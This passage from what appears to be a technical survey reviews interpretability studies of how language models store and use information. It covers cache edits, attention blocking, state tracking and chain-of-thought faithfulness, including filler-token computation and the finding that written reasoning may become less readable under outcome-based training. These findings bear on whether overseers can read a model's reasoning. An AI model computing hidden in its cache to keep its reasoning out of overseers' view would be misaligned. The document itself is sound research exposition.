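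The notes seem to be concentrated in a few positions. In three models from the Qwen and Llama families, the eight later positions with the largest individual effects together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, eight random positions recovered about half, so either the information was less concentrated in those models or the decision was easier to change.

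Several of these experiments used only 12 or 18 prompts, and most of the prompts were synthetic. The field's own entries also matter more in some tasks. Updating only the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63 when the answer was nearly a copy of the field, and 0.55 when Li edited a fact in a user profile stored in Llama-3.1-70B's cache. The evidence that later entries control the decision is strongest when the model has to derive its answer from several pieces of the prompt.

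### The same edit when the model reasons in text

In all the field-only failures above, the models had to answer immediately. When Qwen3-8B first wrote out its reasoning, the same edit raised its rate of correct decisions from 0 to 100 per cent, even though the outdated notes were still in the cache.

Li suggests that the model looks up the field again while it reasons and works out a new conclusion. In one recorded example, Qwen3-8B generated 926 tokens of reasoning with the edited cache, compared with 249 after a clean prefill, so the computation the edit skipped seems to have moved into the reasoning. How well this works depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a correction to the end of the prompt was more reliable than editing the stored fact, even with reasoning.

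Such a correction also works without reasoning. When a line giving the new value was placed after the old notes, Qwen3-8B made the right decision in all eight test tasks. The old entries can stay in the cache as long as later ones outweigh them. Therefore, if a model ignores an edited field when it answers at once, that result may not hold for the same model with reasoning switched on.

### Hiding a record and rebuilding what follows it

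In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid the source of a fact by blocking attention to chosen positions. They set those positions' match scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gave them a weight of exactly zero. The block applied while the model processed the question and generated its answer, and it did not change any stored key or value.

The researchers tested this on 600 histories that each contain an update and require two to four links to answer a question. In one example, the early records say that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien, that Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later record then makes Stanton the creator of Abe Sapien. If asked who employs the creator of Abe Sapien, the model should now answer "Pixar", or "Dark Horse Comics" if the question is about the earlier records. The researchers hid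 the old record that connects Abe Sapien to Mignola but left the words "Dark Horse Comics" visible.

If the model still answers the historical question, the connection may have survived in later entries, which the model computed while the old record was visible. To test this, the researchers compared two further changes. In a rebuild, they hid the old records and recomputed every entry from the first hidden record onwards, keeping all positions the same. In a compaction, they deleted the hidden entries and moved the later ones up to close the gap. Many models encode a position by rotating the keys by an angle that depends on the position, so moving an entry only requires rotating its keys again, which leaves its content unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

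| Model and question | Nothing hidden | Old records blocked | Blocked, later entries rebuilt | Hidden entries deleted, later ones moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, historical | 88.2 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, historical | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, historical | 97.0 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, current | 82.5 | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, current | 46.0 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
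| Qwen3-32B, current | 82.0 | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 |

Blocking alone lowered scores on the historical questions by 6 to 15 points. Rebuilding the later entries lowered them by another 20 to 41 points, while moving those entries made almost no difference. The models were therefore using information from the hidden records that remained in the content of the later entries. That information interfered with current questions, since both Qwen models answered those better after a rebuild. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B was too small to rule out chance.

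The models might have known some of these facts from training, so the researchers also asked the historical questions without any history, then looked only at those each model got wrong. With the history present and the old records blocked, the models answered 72 to 80 per cent of these correctly. When the researchers instead deleted the records from the text and ran prefill again, the models answered 32 to 57 per cent correctly, a difference that knowledge from training can't explain.

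If the record about Mignola's employer comes after the one about Abe Sapien, attention can add the missing connection, that Mignola created the character, to the cache entry for the second "Mignola". Blocking attention to the first record at question time doesn't remove that information from the later entry. In a test with long numbered lists of facts, Gemma 4 26B-A4B quoted an outdated record, with its number, subject and old value, in 242 of 373 answers. It still did so in 96 answers after the researchers blocked attention to all outdated records. The quotations disappeared only when the researchers recomputed the cache from text without those records.

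The connection seems to be spread across more than a handful of entries. When the researchers rebuilt only the 30 per cent of later entries that a full rebuild would change most, Qwen3-4B's historical score fell from 74.0 to 56.7, less than half of the loss from a full rebuild. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the eight influential positions in Li's experiments, because those had the largest effect on the decision rather than the largest change. The size of an entry's change can be a poor guide to its effect on the decision. In Li's tests, a method that recomputes the 15 per cent of entries with the largest changes led to the right decision only 13 per cent of the time.

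Blocking sometimes removes information a model needs. Zhou and colleagues also wrote records such as "Duration = 12 hours", followed by "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". Qwen3-32B gave the complete answer, "18 hours", in all 60 cases when it could see both records, but in only 36 when the first was blocked. When they deleted the first record and recomputed the cache, it did so in only 3. The later cache entries had therefore preserved the unit, but not reliably. When they blocked only the number 12 and left "hours" visible, all 60 answers were correct.

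Tests with questions about the revision history of Wikipedia articles showed little sign of such preservation. When every version except the last was blocked, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of complete answers fell from 68.3 to 14.1 per cent, lower than the 21.3 per cent it reached after deletion and recomputation. Part of this fall came from answers that ran until they hit the length limit. Still, later entries can preserve a link between two names but may be unable to preserve the details of whole documents.

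### State that builds up through the layers

Some transformers do compute an up-to-date state at every position. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the cups task, using sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. At every position, the model had to output the current arrangement.

To find out how the models did it, the researchers used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement and so end in different arrangements. They ran the model on one sequence and, at a chosen layer, replaced the residual streams of the first few positions with those from the other sequence. If the final answer changes, the information about the first rearrangement must still be in the replaced positions at that layer; otherwise, it has already moved to later positions.

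Different methods would produce different patterns. In a model that updates the arrangement one step per layer, the information would move one position per layer. In a model that finds the answer within a fixed number of layers, replacing early positions would stop working after those layers, no matter how long the sequence is. If the model merges neighbouring stretches by the doubling method, the number of positions the researchers have to replace should roughly double with each layer.

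The trained models matched the doubling pattern or a variant of it. In the variant, early layers work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and doubling then determines which of the remaining arrangements is correct. The early layers in these models contain heads that attend to the rearrangements with an odd number of swaps, much like the shortcut of counting switches in the corridor. Results from linear probes were consistent with the transplants, since the share of positions at which the probes could read the current arrangement grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers caution that these two methods would produce the observed patterns, but other methods might too. They found no evidence that any model simulates the sequence step by step.

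### Computed in advance or gathered on request

These models compute the current arrangement at each position, whereas Tang and colleagues' models seem to wait for a question before computing it. The cache experiments appear to support advance computation, because later entries contain information that the model derived from earlier ones.

Much of this conflict arises because the tests detect different things. The probes in the box study tested for a complete and current list of contents. Zhou and colleagues' rebuild can detect any useful information that later entries took from a hidden record, which could be as little as a link between two names. A model can attach such links to later words without keeping a list up to date. The box study even describes heads that bind an object to its box within the sentence that says the object was put there.

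The word "prefill" can also mislead, because the prompt includes the question. In one of Li's examples, some of the most influential positions were at the end of the access rule, before the user's request, and others were in the instruction to choose an action, after the request. The model may have gathered some of those notes only after reading the request. Zhou and colleagues' experiments avoid this ambiguity because the models processed the history before they received the question.

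The remaining difference between the box and rearrangement tasks could depend on whether the model can predict the question. At the end of a box story, the contents of all seven boxes are settled, but nothing indicates which box the question will name, so a model that prepared every answer would waste most of the work. In the rearrangement task, the question is the same at every position. Li's customer-support prompts also have one obvious conclusion as soon as the field and the rule have both appeared. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it in isolation. Researchers could do so by naming the box at the start of the story and checking whether its contents become readable after each operation. Predictability also can't be the only factor, because later entries in Zhou and colleagues' histories preserved connections that only a question about the past would need.

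Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects matters. "Put the watch into Box 1" names the watch and gives its new place, so the latest sentence about the watch is enough to find it. "Swap positions 2 and 3" doesn't mention what is in those positions, so its effect depends on everything that came before. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) formally distinguishes tasks in which nothing overwrites a stored value, tasks in which each write sets a new value outright, and tasks with no restriction on how an update changes the state. Box operations are of the second kind, so lookup is sufficient, while rearrangements are of the third. But a model won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one exists. For three objects, there is a method that needs only a fixed number of layers, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that relied on it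 alone.

The rearrangement models were also trained differently, with feedback on the correct state after every step. The box study used ordinary pretrained language models, whose training did not specifically reward keeping track of seven boxes. Li, Guo and Andreas also showed that earlier training can change which method a model learns for the same task. Models that first learned to tell odd from even later learned the variant that begins with this distinction. Models pretrained on ordinary text could still learn to track the state, and preliminary tests with instructions in English gave similar results, so ordinary language is probably not what prevents state tracking in the box stories.

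The evidence best fits an explanation that combines training with whether objects are named. Feedback after every step rewards computing the state at every step, and when objects are unnamed, a model can't look up their latest mention. But the two studies differ in both respects, so they can't show how much each contributes. Fine-tuning a model on box stories with a question after every operation would change the training but not the naming.

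### Block, rebuild, transplant

The three interventions on the cache test different things, and researchers can apply them in sequence. In the plain corridor, they would let the attention agent walk past a "left" sign to the junction and then make the changes in this table. They would repeat this with "right" signs, because otherwise an agent that always turns left would seem to remember the sign.

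| Change | If the agent still turns left | If it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| At the junction, block attention to the sign | The direction can reach the decision by another route | The agent needs to read the sign directly |
| Keep the block and rebuild the entries for cells two to nine with the sign hidden | The direction comes from somewhere else, such as the agent's position near one wall | The later entries carried the direction |
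| Restore the original cache, then replace the entries for cells two to nine with those from a "right" run | The visible sign outweighs the later entries | If it turns right, the later entries outweigh the visible sign |

The effect of a block depends on when it starts. If it starts only at the junction, cells two to nine keep any information they received from the sign. If it is already active while the model processes those cells, they receive none, and the block is a rebuild. Two researchers could therefore both report that they "blocked attention to the sign" and get opposite results.

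Performance may drop after blocking even if the later entries contain the direction, because the agent may not be able to use them well without the sign, or the block itself may have disturbed the agent. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared their results with blocks on the same number of irrelevant tokens. If blocking has no effect, researchers should first check whether the text repeats the information. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the history contained both an old fact and a written conclusion drawn from it. Blocking the fact raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on current questions from 18 to 46 out of 50, and blocking the conclusion as well raised it to 50.

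Rebuilding can change how a model answers as well as what information it has. In the same test, with a neutral sentence in place of the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B answered all 50 questions about the past correctly when the old fact was blocked, but only 8 after a rebuild. It answered "UNKNOWN" to the other 42, even though there were only two possible values and it could have worked out the old one from the new one. The rebuild had made the model less likely to give a value it could infer, but the score alone would have suggested forgetting.

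The transplant avoids part of this problem, because the donor entries come from a run in which the sign was visible. Researchers still need a control donor run with the same sign, and the entries have to fit their new positions. When Li moved a block of cached text without rotating its keys to match the new position, agreement with a full recomputation was 18 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when the keys were rotated. Researchers can also transplant entries at positions whose text has no relevant content, such as filler tokens.

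If the agent turns left after the block and also after the transplant, it probably has two usable copies of the direction and relies on the sign when it can attend to it. Researchers can confirm this by combining the two changes. With the sign blocked and the later entries taken from a "right" run, the agent should turn right. If it still turns left, the direction must reach the junction by a route that neither change affects, which in a hybrid model could be the recurrent state.

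## How written reasoning carries intermediate results

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model generates before its answer and that then becomes part of its context. Attention can't carry a result from a transformer's upper layers back to its lower ones, but if the model writes the result down, the lower layers can process it as input in later steps.

### From the last layer to the first

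Suppose a language model in the switch corridor has read the sign "left" and now passes a switch. Its layers work out that the correct direction is "right", and by the last layer this result is part of the vector hₜ in the residual stream at the current position. Three operations turn the result into text and feed it back in:

pₜ = softmax(W hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ pₜ

eₜ₊₁ = E[xₜ₊₁]

The matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, say 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "left". The software draws one token from these probabilities. The model then looks up that token's vector in a table E and feeds it into the first layer at the next position. In their survey of the theory, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out that the model's own computation is deterministic and that randomness enters only when the software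 draws a token. If the software always takes the most probable token, the whole cycle is deterministic.

Once a model writes out an intermediate result, every layer at later positions can use it. This matters because trained models can form such results only in late layers. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found that in a small Qwen model, probes could read the next intermediate value only from about layer 20 onward at the preceding token.

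Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how long a chain of computation can get between one written token and the next. They count elementary operations on at most two numbers, so adding up four numbers takes two steps. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

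steps, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps, but each additional written token can extend the chain by a whole new pass through the model. The formula gives an upper limit, and the model may use far less of it.

Sampling also turns a set of probabilities into a definite word that later steps read. Before the draw, the model gave "left" a probability of 0.1. Afterwards, the text contains either "left" or "right". This matters most when the earlier text doesn't determine the answer, as when a model has to think of a number between 1 and 100. If all 100 numbers are equally likely, drawing one adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of new information to the text.

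The text doesn't include the rest of the vector hₜ. The word "right" has the same entry in the table E whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.51, so the text doesn't show how close the decision was. That information can reach later steps only through the cache.

### About 17 bits per token

One token can carry at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, that is

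log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits

In the version with 8 billion parameters, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, so writing out one vector in full would take nearly 3,900 tokens.

A token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A note that says "left" or "right" carries one bit if both are equally likely. If the preceding text already makes one of them 99 per cent likely, the note carries 0.08 bits on average. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, so most of its tokens carry much less than 17 bits.

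*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that such a restricted channel creates an incentive to pack as much information as possible into the tokens. It also mentions models that reason in "abstract" tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary but don't correspond to words. The model samples and rereads these tokens in the same way, but a person can't simply read them. Whether written reasoning is readable therefore depends on training as well as on the mechanism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be readable when the model was trained to imitate human text, and less reliably readable when training also rewarded the text for leading to correct answers.

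Some experimental models feed the last layer's vector back into the first layer instead of sampling a token. Like a sampled token, this "continuous thought" makes a result available to every layer, but it can pass on thousands of numbers at once and doesn't commit the model to one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it unclear whether people could interpret these vectors.

### The switch corridor in text

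In this example, the sign shows "left" and there are switches in cells three, six and seven. The agent writes the current direction at the sign and after each switch.

| Cell | What the agent sees | Last written direction | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign: "left" | none | "left" |
| 3 | switch | "left" | "right" |
| 6 | switch | "right" | "left" |
| 7 | switch | "left" | "right" |
| 10 | junction | "right" | nothing, it turns right |

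For each update, the agent needs only the last direction it wrote and the new switch, so it doesn't have to look at the sign again or count the earlier switches. It uses the same number of layers at the hundredth switch as at the first, so the depth limit no longer restricts how many switches it can handle.

This works only because the agent writes down results. If it wrote "passed a switch" each time, the text would just repeat its observations, and the agent would still have to count the switches at the junction. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argues that written text can serve as memory when the state is easy to put into words, but that the model must still interpret the whole text with a fixed number of layers each time it generates a token. Long texts also run into memory limits, so the software eventually has to shorten them, which requires choosing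 what to keep. In the corridor, that choice is easy because the agent needs only the last direction.

The agent reads its notes through attention, so a written value can be as hard to look up as any other token. At cell seven, the text contains "left", "right" and "left", and the agent needs the newest. Suppose the newest note's match score is 3 higher than those of the older notes. It gets 95 per cent of the attention weight against one older note, but only 29 per cent against 50. A model can avoid this search by writing the direction again in every cell, just before using it. The direction is then the current token, and its vector is already in the residual stream when the next update begins.

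### Durable, but possibly wrong

A written word doesn't fade as a recurrent state can. Each time the model processes a word such as "right", it starts from the same full-strength vector, however weak the result that led the model to write it. If the model writes the wrong word, that word's vector is also at full strength.

Suppose the agent writes the wrong direction at each switch with probability e, independently of its other errors, and always relies on its last note. Two errors cancel out, so after n switches the direction is correct with probability

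(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

If the agent makes an error on one per cent of switches, it is right 97 per cent of the time after three switches, but only 57 per cent of the time after 100. It could correct a mistake by going back to the sign and recounting, but then it would no longer depend on its notes alone.

A note can also be accurate but incomplete. Say the sign was blurred and the evidence favoured "left" with a probability of 0.7, but the agent wrote only "left". Before the junction it sees a second sign, which shows "right" and is correct 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "left" is now

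(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so the agent should turn right. An agent that takes its note as certain will turn left. Writing "left, 70 per cent sure" would have kept the missing information, at the cost of a few more tokens.

In the number game that Mozer and colleagues played with Gemini 3, the model wrote down 42 as the number to be guessed. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but it answered "lower" again when the user guessed 42. The note was correct and complete, but writing it didn't ensure that the model would use it.

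The transcript contains no new reasoning before the second answer, so the model probably had to find 42 and compare it with the guess in a single pass. It may have failed to find the number, compared it incorrectly, or just repeated its last answer, and we can't tell which from one conversation. Zhu and colleagues found clearer cases of unused notes in multiplication problems, where their model sometimes left out a written carry when multiplying by 1 and just copied the other number.

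### What more written steps can add

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that written steps can greatly extend what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. If a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, can compute something with T gates, such a transformer can compute it with a number of written tokens proportional to T.

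The proof uses one written token for each gate in the circuit. The encoding of each position specifies the next gate's type and where to find its inputs. Attention retrieves the input values, the feedforward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token. The circuit may be thousands of gates deep, but computing each token takes only a few layers because the values it depends on are already in the text. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

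The theorem holds even if each stored number has a fixed number of bits, as long as the dimension of the vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. It also allows a different transformer for every input length, with the circuit's wiring built into its position encoding. So the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but someone has to know the circuit to construct them.

Without written steps, fixed-precision transformers with a fixed number of layers can't tell an odd count from an even one for arbitrarily long inputs. They therefore fail at the switch corridor if it is long enough, but succeed if they can write one note per cell.

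Very short reasoning adds little to what a model can compute, because a parallel circuit can check every possible reasoning text at once. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes ten notes, each either "left" or "right", there are only 1,024 possible texts. For each text, the circuit computes what the model would write at every step, then keeps the one text whose notes all match. With 1,000 notes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many to check this way.

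In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how the gain depends on the number of written steps. They let the precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, where n is the number of input tokens.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
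|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, which probably excludes the five-cup task |
| About log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About n | Every regular language, including the switches and the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention, which divides all its weight equally among the best-matching positions. They also assume a slightly more flexible form of layer normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between layers) than standard transformers use.

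For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal use the same method as the table for the switch corridor. The last written state is the current token, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feedforward network computes the new state. The difficult part is finding the right symbol, because here the model has read the whole input before it starts to write. After k written states it needs input number k. It computes 1/k by spreading attention evenly over k positions, only one of which has the value 1, and each input position j similarly has the value 1/j. The match score

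(1/(jk) + 1) / √((1/j² + 1)(1/k² + 1))

equals 1 only when j = k.

With exact arithmetic and idealised attention, this always finds the right symbol, but the margin soon becomes tiny. When the target is the third symbol, the fourth scores 0.997, against 1 for the third. When the target is the hundredth, the next symbol scores 0.999999995, which rounds to 1 in 16-bit arithmetic. Trained models have other ways to find a position, so the small margin doesn't limit what they can do, but it shows how much the proof depends on exact arithmetic and idealised attention.

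In the polynomial-time case, the model simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model can add to its text but can't edit it, so each token it writes records one change to the tape. It reads a tape cell by using attention to find the most recent change to that cell. Older values remain in the text, so the construction relies on attention always retrieving the newest one.

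Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits also apply to trained models, but that the constructions don't show that models can learn to use written steps effectively. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge is to relate the theory to trained models.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks, including the five-cup task, and found some evidence that models can learn to use written intermediate results. In one condition, the model learned to write the arrangement after each step and read it back. In another, it received the same arrangements as training targets but never read them. The models that read their own intermediate results could solve the task, while accuracy without reading them was mostly around 20 per cent, no better than guessing one of five positions. Both conditions used the same training targets, so the extra training signal can't explain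 the difference. The researchers designed the format of the notes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover a useful format on its own.

### How a trained model updates what it has written

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined this kind of update inside trained models. A finite-state automaton is a machine that recognises a regular language, and its next state depends only on its current state and the next input. The switch corridor is an automaton with two states. The researchers trained small transformers, similar to GPT-2, on tasks with 60 states, including one as hard as the five-cup task. Each model read all the inputs m₁ to mₙ, then wrote the states q₁ to qₙ one by one.

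To write state qᵢ, the model needs the last written state qᵢ₋₁ and the input mᵢ. Zhang and colleagues transplanted activations from runs with a different next state, one component at a time. The largest effects came from the first feedforward network at the position of mᵢ and the last few at the position of qᵢ₋₁. The last one accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's score.

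In that last network, the researchers matched 90 per cent of the neurons (individual units) they examined to a particular next state. Each of these neurons became active for the combinations of last state and next input that lead to its state. In the switch corridor, a neuron for "right" would respond to "left" followed by a switch and to "right" followed by an empty cell. Combinations activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they led to different states.

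The update needs attention because the input mᵢ has no other way to reach the position where the model computes the next state, and the researchers found heads that carry it there. Transplanting individual attention heads had little effect, but if several heads carry the same information, replacing one of them may change very little.

The models relied heavily on the last state written in the text. They still predicted the next state almost perfectly when earlier states were wrong, but when the last one was wrong, their accuracy fell to 0.017, or about one in 60, the rate expected from guessing.

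Training can change how a model relies on the last written state, even when the text is identical. After the researchers included wrong last states in the training texts, accuracy on texts with this error rose to 0.896. Probes could then read the correct previous state from the model's activations, even though the written one was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the correct state from its internal vectors at an earlier position. Alternatively, it might go back to the last correct note and apply two inputs at once.

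In another experiment, the researchers randomly left states out of the training texts. Using probes at the current position, they could then read the next state and the two after it, with the later states appearing in deeper layers. The model had therefore computed further ahead than it had written.

The method that models learned from sequences of up to 20 inputs didn't work well on longer ones. They got 99 per cent of sequences right at length 20, but only 24 per cent at length 24 and none at length 30. The rule for computing the next state is the same at every length, so the models may have had trouble finding the right input, though the study doesn't establish this. The corridor agent wouldn't have that problem, because it sees each switch just as it needs to update its note.

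These were small models, each trained on a single artificial task with the correct state written out at almost every step. A general language model itself determines what to write and when, so it may use its text less consistently.

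## Tests of written reasoning: editing, deleting and withholding the text

An agent that writes "right" and then turns right may not have used the written word. The model had already worked out "right" before generating the word, and that result may still be in the cache at the preceding position. The turn could depend on the cached vectors rather than on the word.

The two possibilities are hard to tell apart because later steps read only the keys and values stored at the word's position, which combine the word with information that attention brought in from earlier positions. Researchers therefore need to find out which part of this combined information the later steps use.

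### Changing a word or changing its cache entries

In a text edit, researchers replace "right" with "left" and let the model recompute the entries from that position on. The earlier entries do not change, including those from the position where the model worked out "right". If the agent then turns left, the new word influenced its action more than the earlier result did.

A cache edit changes the vectors stored with the written words but leaves the words the same. Suppose another agent writes only "switch" at every switch, so its notes are the same whether the sign showed "left" or "right". Researchers copy the vectors stored with those notes from a "right" run into a "left" run. If the agent then turns right instead of left, the vectors contained a direction that was not in the text of the notes.

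The text edit supports the claim that the agent uses what it wrote, while the cache edit shows that it uses something it did not write. Researchers could describe either result by saying that they changed the agent's reasoning and its decision changed, but that description would leave out this difference.

After editing the text, researchers also have to decide what to do with the notes that follow. In the earlier corridor, the sign says "left" and there are switches in cells three, six and seven. Suppose an agent there always updates its last note, and the researchers change its note in cell three from "right" to "left".

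| | Cell 1 | Cell 3 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | left | right | left | right | right |
| Cell 3 edited, later notes kept | left | left | left | right | right |
| Cell 3 edited, later notes written again | left | left | right | left | left |

If the later notes stay, the agent relies on the old note from cell seven and turns right, so the note in cell three appears to have no effect. The agent's dependence on that note shows only when it writes the later notes again. An agent that went back to the sign and recounted at every switch would still write "left" in cell six and "right" in cell seven after the edit, and would still turn right.

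### Changing a number in written arithmetic

Zhu and colleagues edited a number in the model's text and deleted everything after it, so the model had to write the rest again. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was long multiplication, with every digit and carry written out. The other was finding the largest sum along any path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For each cell, the model wrote the best possible sum, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the sums above it and to its left. If the top-left corner of the grid has 15 and 5 in the first row and 41 and 61 below, these sums are 15, 20, 56 and 117.

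The model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps, but without them it had trouble multiplying even two three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones.

To find out which tokens matter, the researchers removed the words from the multiplication texts, leaving only numbers and symbols. For example, "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Models trained on the shortened texts did about as well as models trained on the full ones, and sometimes better, so the words were unnecessary for learning to multiply. But because the researchers trained separate models for the short format, the result doesn't show that a model trained on full sentences could multiply without the words.

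In another version, the model wrote its intermediate results as vectors instead of ordinary tokens. For each digit-by-digit multiplication, it wrote a single vector with one entry for each possible digit and carry, and read it back at the next step. Its accuracy hardly changed on multiplication, but it fell by up to about 9 per cent on the grids, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers. When the researchers merged neighbouring cells, so that one step had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding, the model could still produce small values but almost never large ones. This fits the depth limit, since the model needs intermediate results often enough that it can compute each one from the previous ones in a single pass.

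For the edits, the researchers used problems with four-digit numbers and 4 × 4 grids, and replaced one number in each text with another of the same length. An edit succeeded if the model's final answer followed from the changed number. For example, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model multiplied 8,493 by 7, it wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. In multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 edits (74 per cent) succeeded.

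About half of the 2,616 failures were shortcuts, such as the unused carries mentioned earlier. In another 767, the model added up the partial results incorrectly. It may have used the new number and then miscalculated, so these cases don't show that it ignored the edit.

The 74 per cent figure also combines easy and hard cases. Some edits changed a single carry, which the model had to account for in several later numbers. Others changed the final result just before the model repeated it as its answer, so the model only had to copy it.

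The success rate was higher on the grids, but an edit to a grid can count as a success without affecting the model. In one of the researchers' example grids, the last cell contains 45, the sums next to it are 430 and 453, and the answer is 498 (453 + 45). Changing 430 to 439 leaves the correct answer at 498, so a model that ignored the edit would also pass.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that these models use their text, because a model that ignored its written numbers could not have produced thousands of altered products. But each model had learned one task in a fixed format, where later steps use almost every number. A general language model often writes the same fact several times, so editing one mention may change nothing.

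### Keeping the tokens but removing their content

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used two other tests. In one, a truncation test, they cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer with the full text, it didn't need the missing part. But that part may still have influenced the answer in the original run, because a model that has to answer early may do the remaining steps internally. The researchers found that the effect of the text varied widely between tasks.

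In a filler test, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. This separates the effect of the text's content from the effect of the extra computation that more tokens allow. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots gave no benefit, which suggested that the models of 2023 needed the content.

In 2024, however, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens if they are trained on suitable examples. Ryan Greenblatt then found that several commercial models benefit from filler without such training. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18 to 34 per cent with 300 tokens of counting as filler.

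Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied where such models hold their intermediate values, using two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model had to solve a chain of equations, working out a middle variable y before it could find the answer. With filler between the question and the answer, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent in DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent in Kimi K2. Across the tasks, filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because tokens there can't attend to the question.

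Dots are a good place for a cache edit because their text is the same for every problem. The researchers chose 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different values of y. For each pair, they processed both problems with 100 dots, then copied the cache entries at the dots from one problem, the donor, into the other. Among the possible answers, ranked by the model's scores, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th.

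The model changed its answer in 34.7 per cent of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4 per cent. The original question was still visible and conflicted with the transplanted entries. A candidate can also rise hundreds of places in the ranking while its probability remains small. The experiment shows that the entries at the dots hold information about the problem and affect the answer, but other positions may contribute just as much.

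In a further experiment, the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers multiplied the residual stream at the dots by the model's output matrix to see which token each vector made most likely. The first number appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

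The researchers then transplanted entries from a problem with a different first number. Replacing the entries at all the dots moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only those at the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved it up by 65, while replacing those at the other 41 moved it up by 12. The readable positions therefore also matter most for the answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

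### Dots compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also compared how DeepSeek V3 solves the equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps, using 500 examples of each. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With dots, the model spread the same computation over more positions, but the values still appeared in order from lower to higher layers. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

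We would expect this result from the two mechanisms. A written value re-enters the model at the bottom layer, while a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a value back. Dots give the model more positions to compute in, but each chain of dependent steps still has to fit into one pass through the layers.

The comparison is a picture averaged over many examples of one task, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the model uses different algorithms in the two cases. Still, it suggests that success with dots is weak evidence about how a model uses meaningful text. A model may keep an intermediate value in its cache when it can't write the value down, and use the written value when it can.

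### Agents that lose their earlier reasoning

A language-model agent that uses tools typically writes reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, and receives the result. The software then sends the growing history back to the model for its next step. If the software leaves out the earlier reasoning, the model still receives its earlier actions and their results, but not the plans and conclusions it wrote in between.

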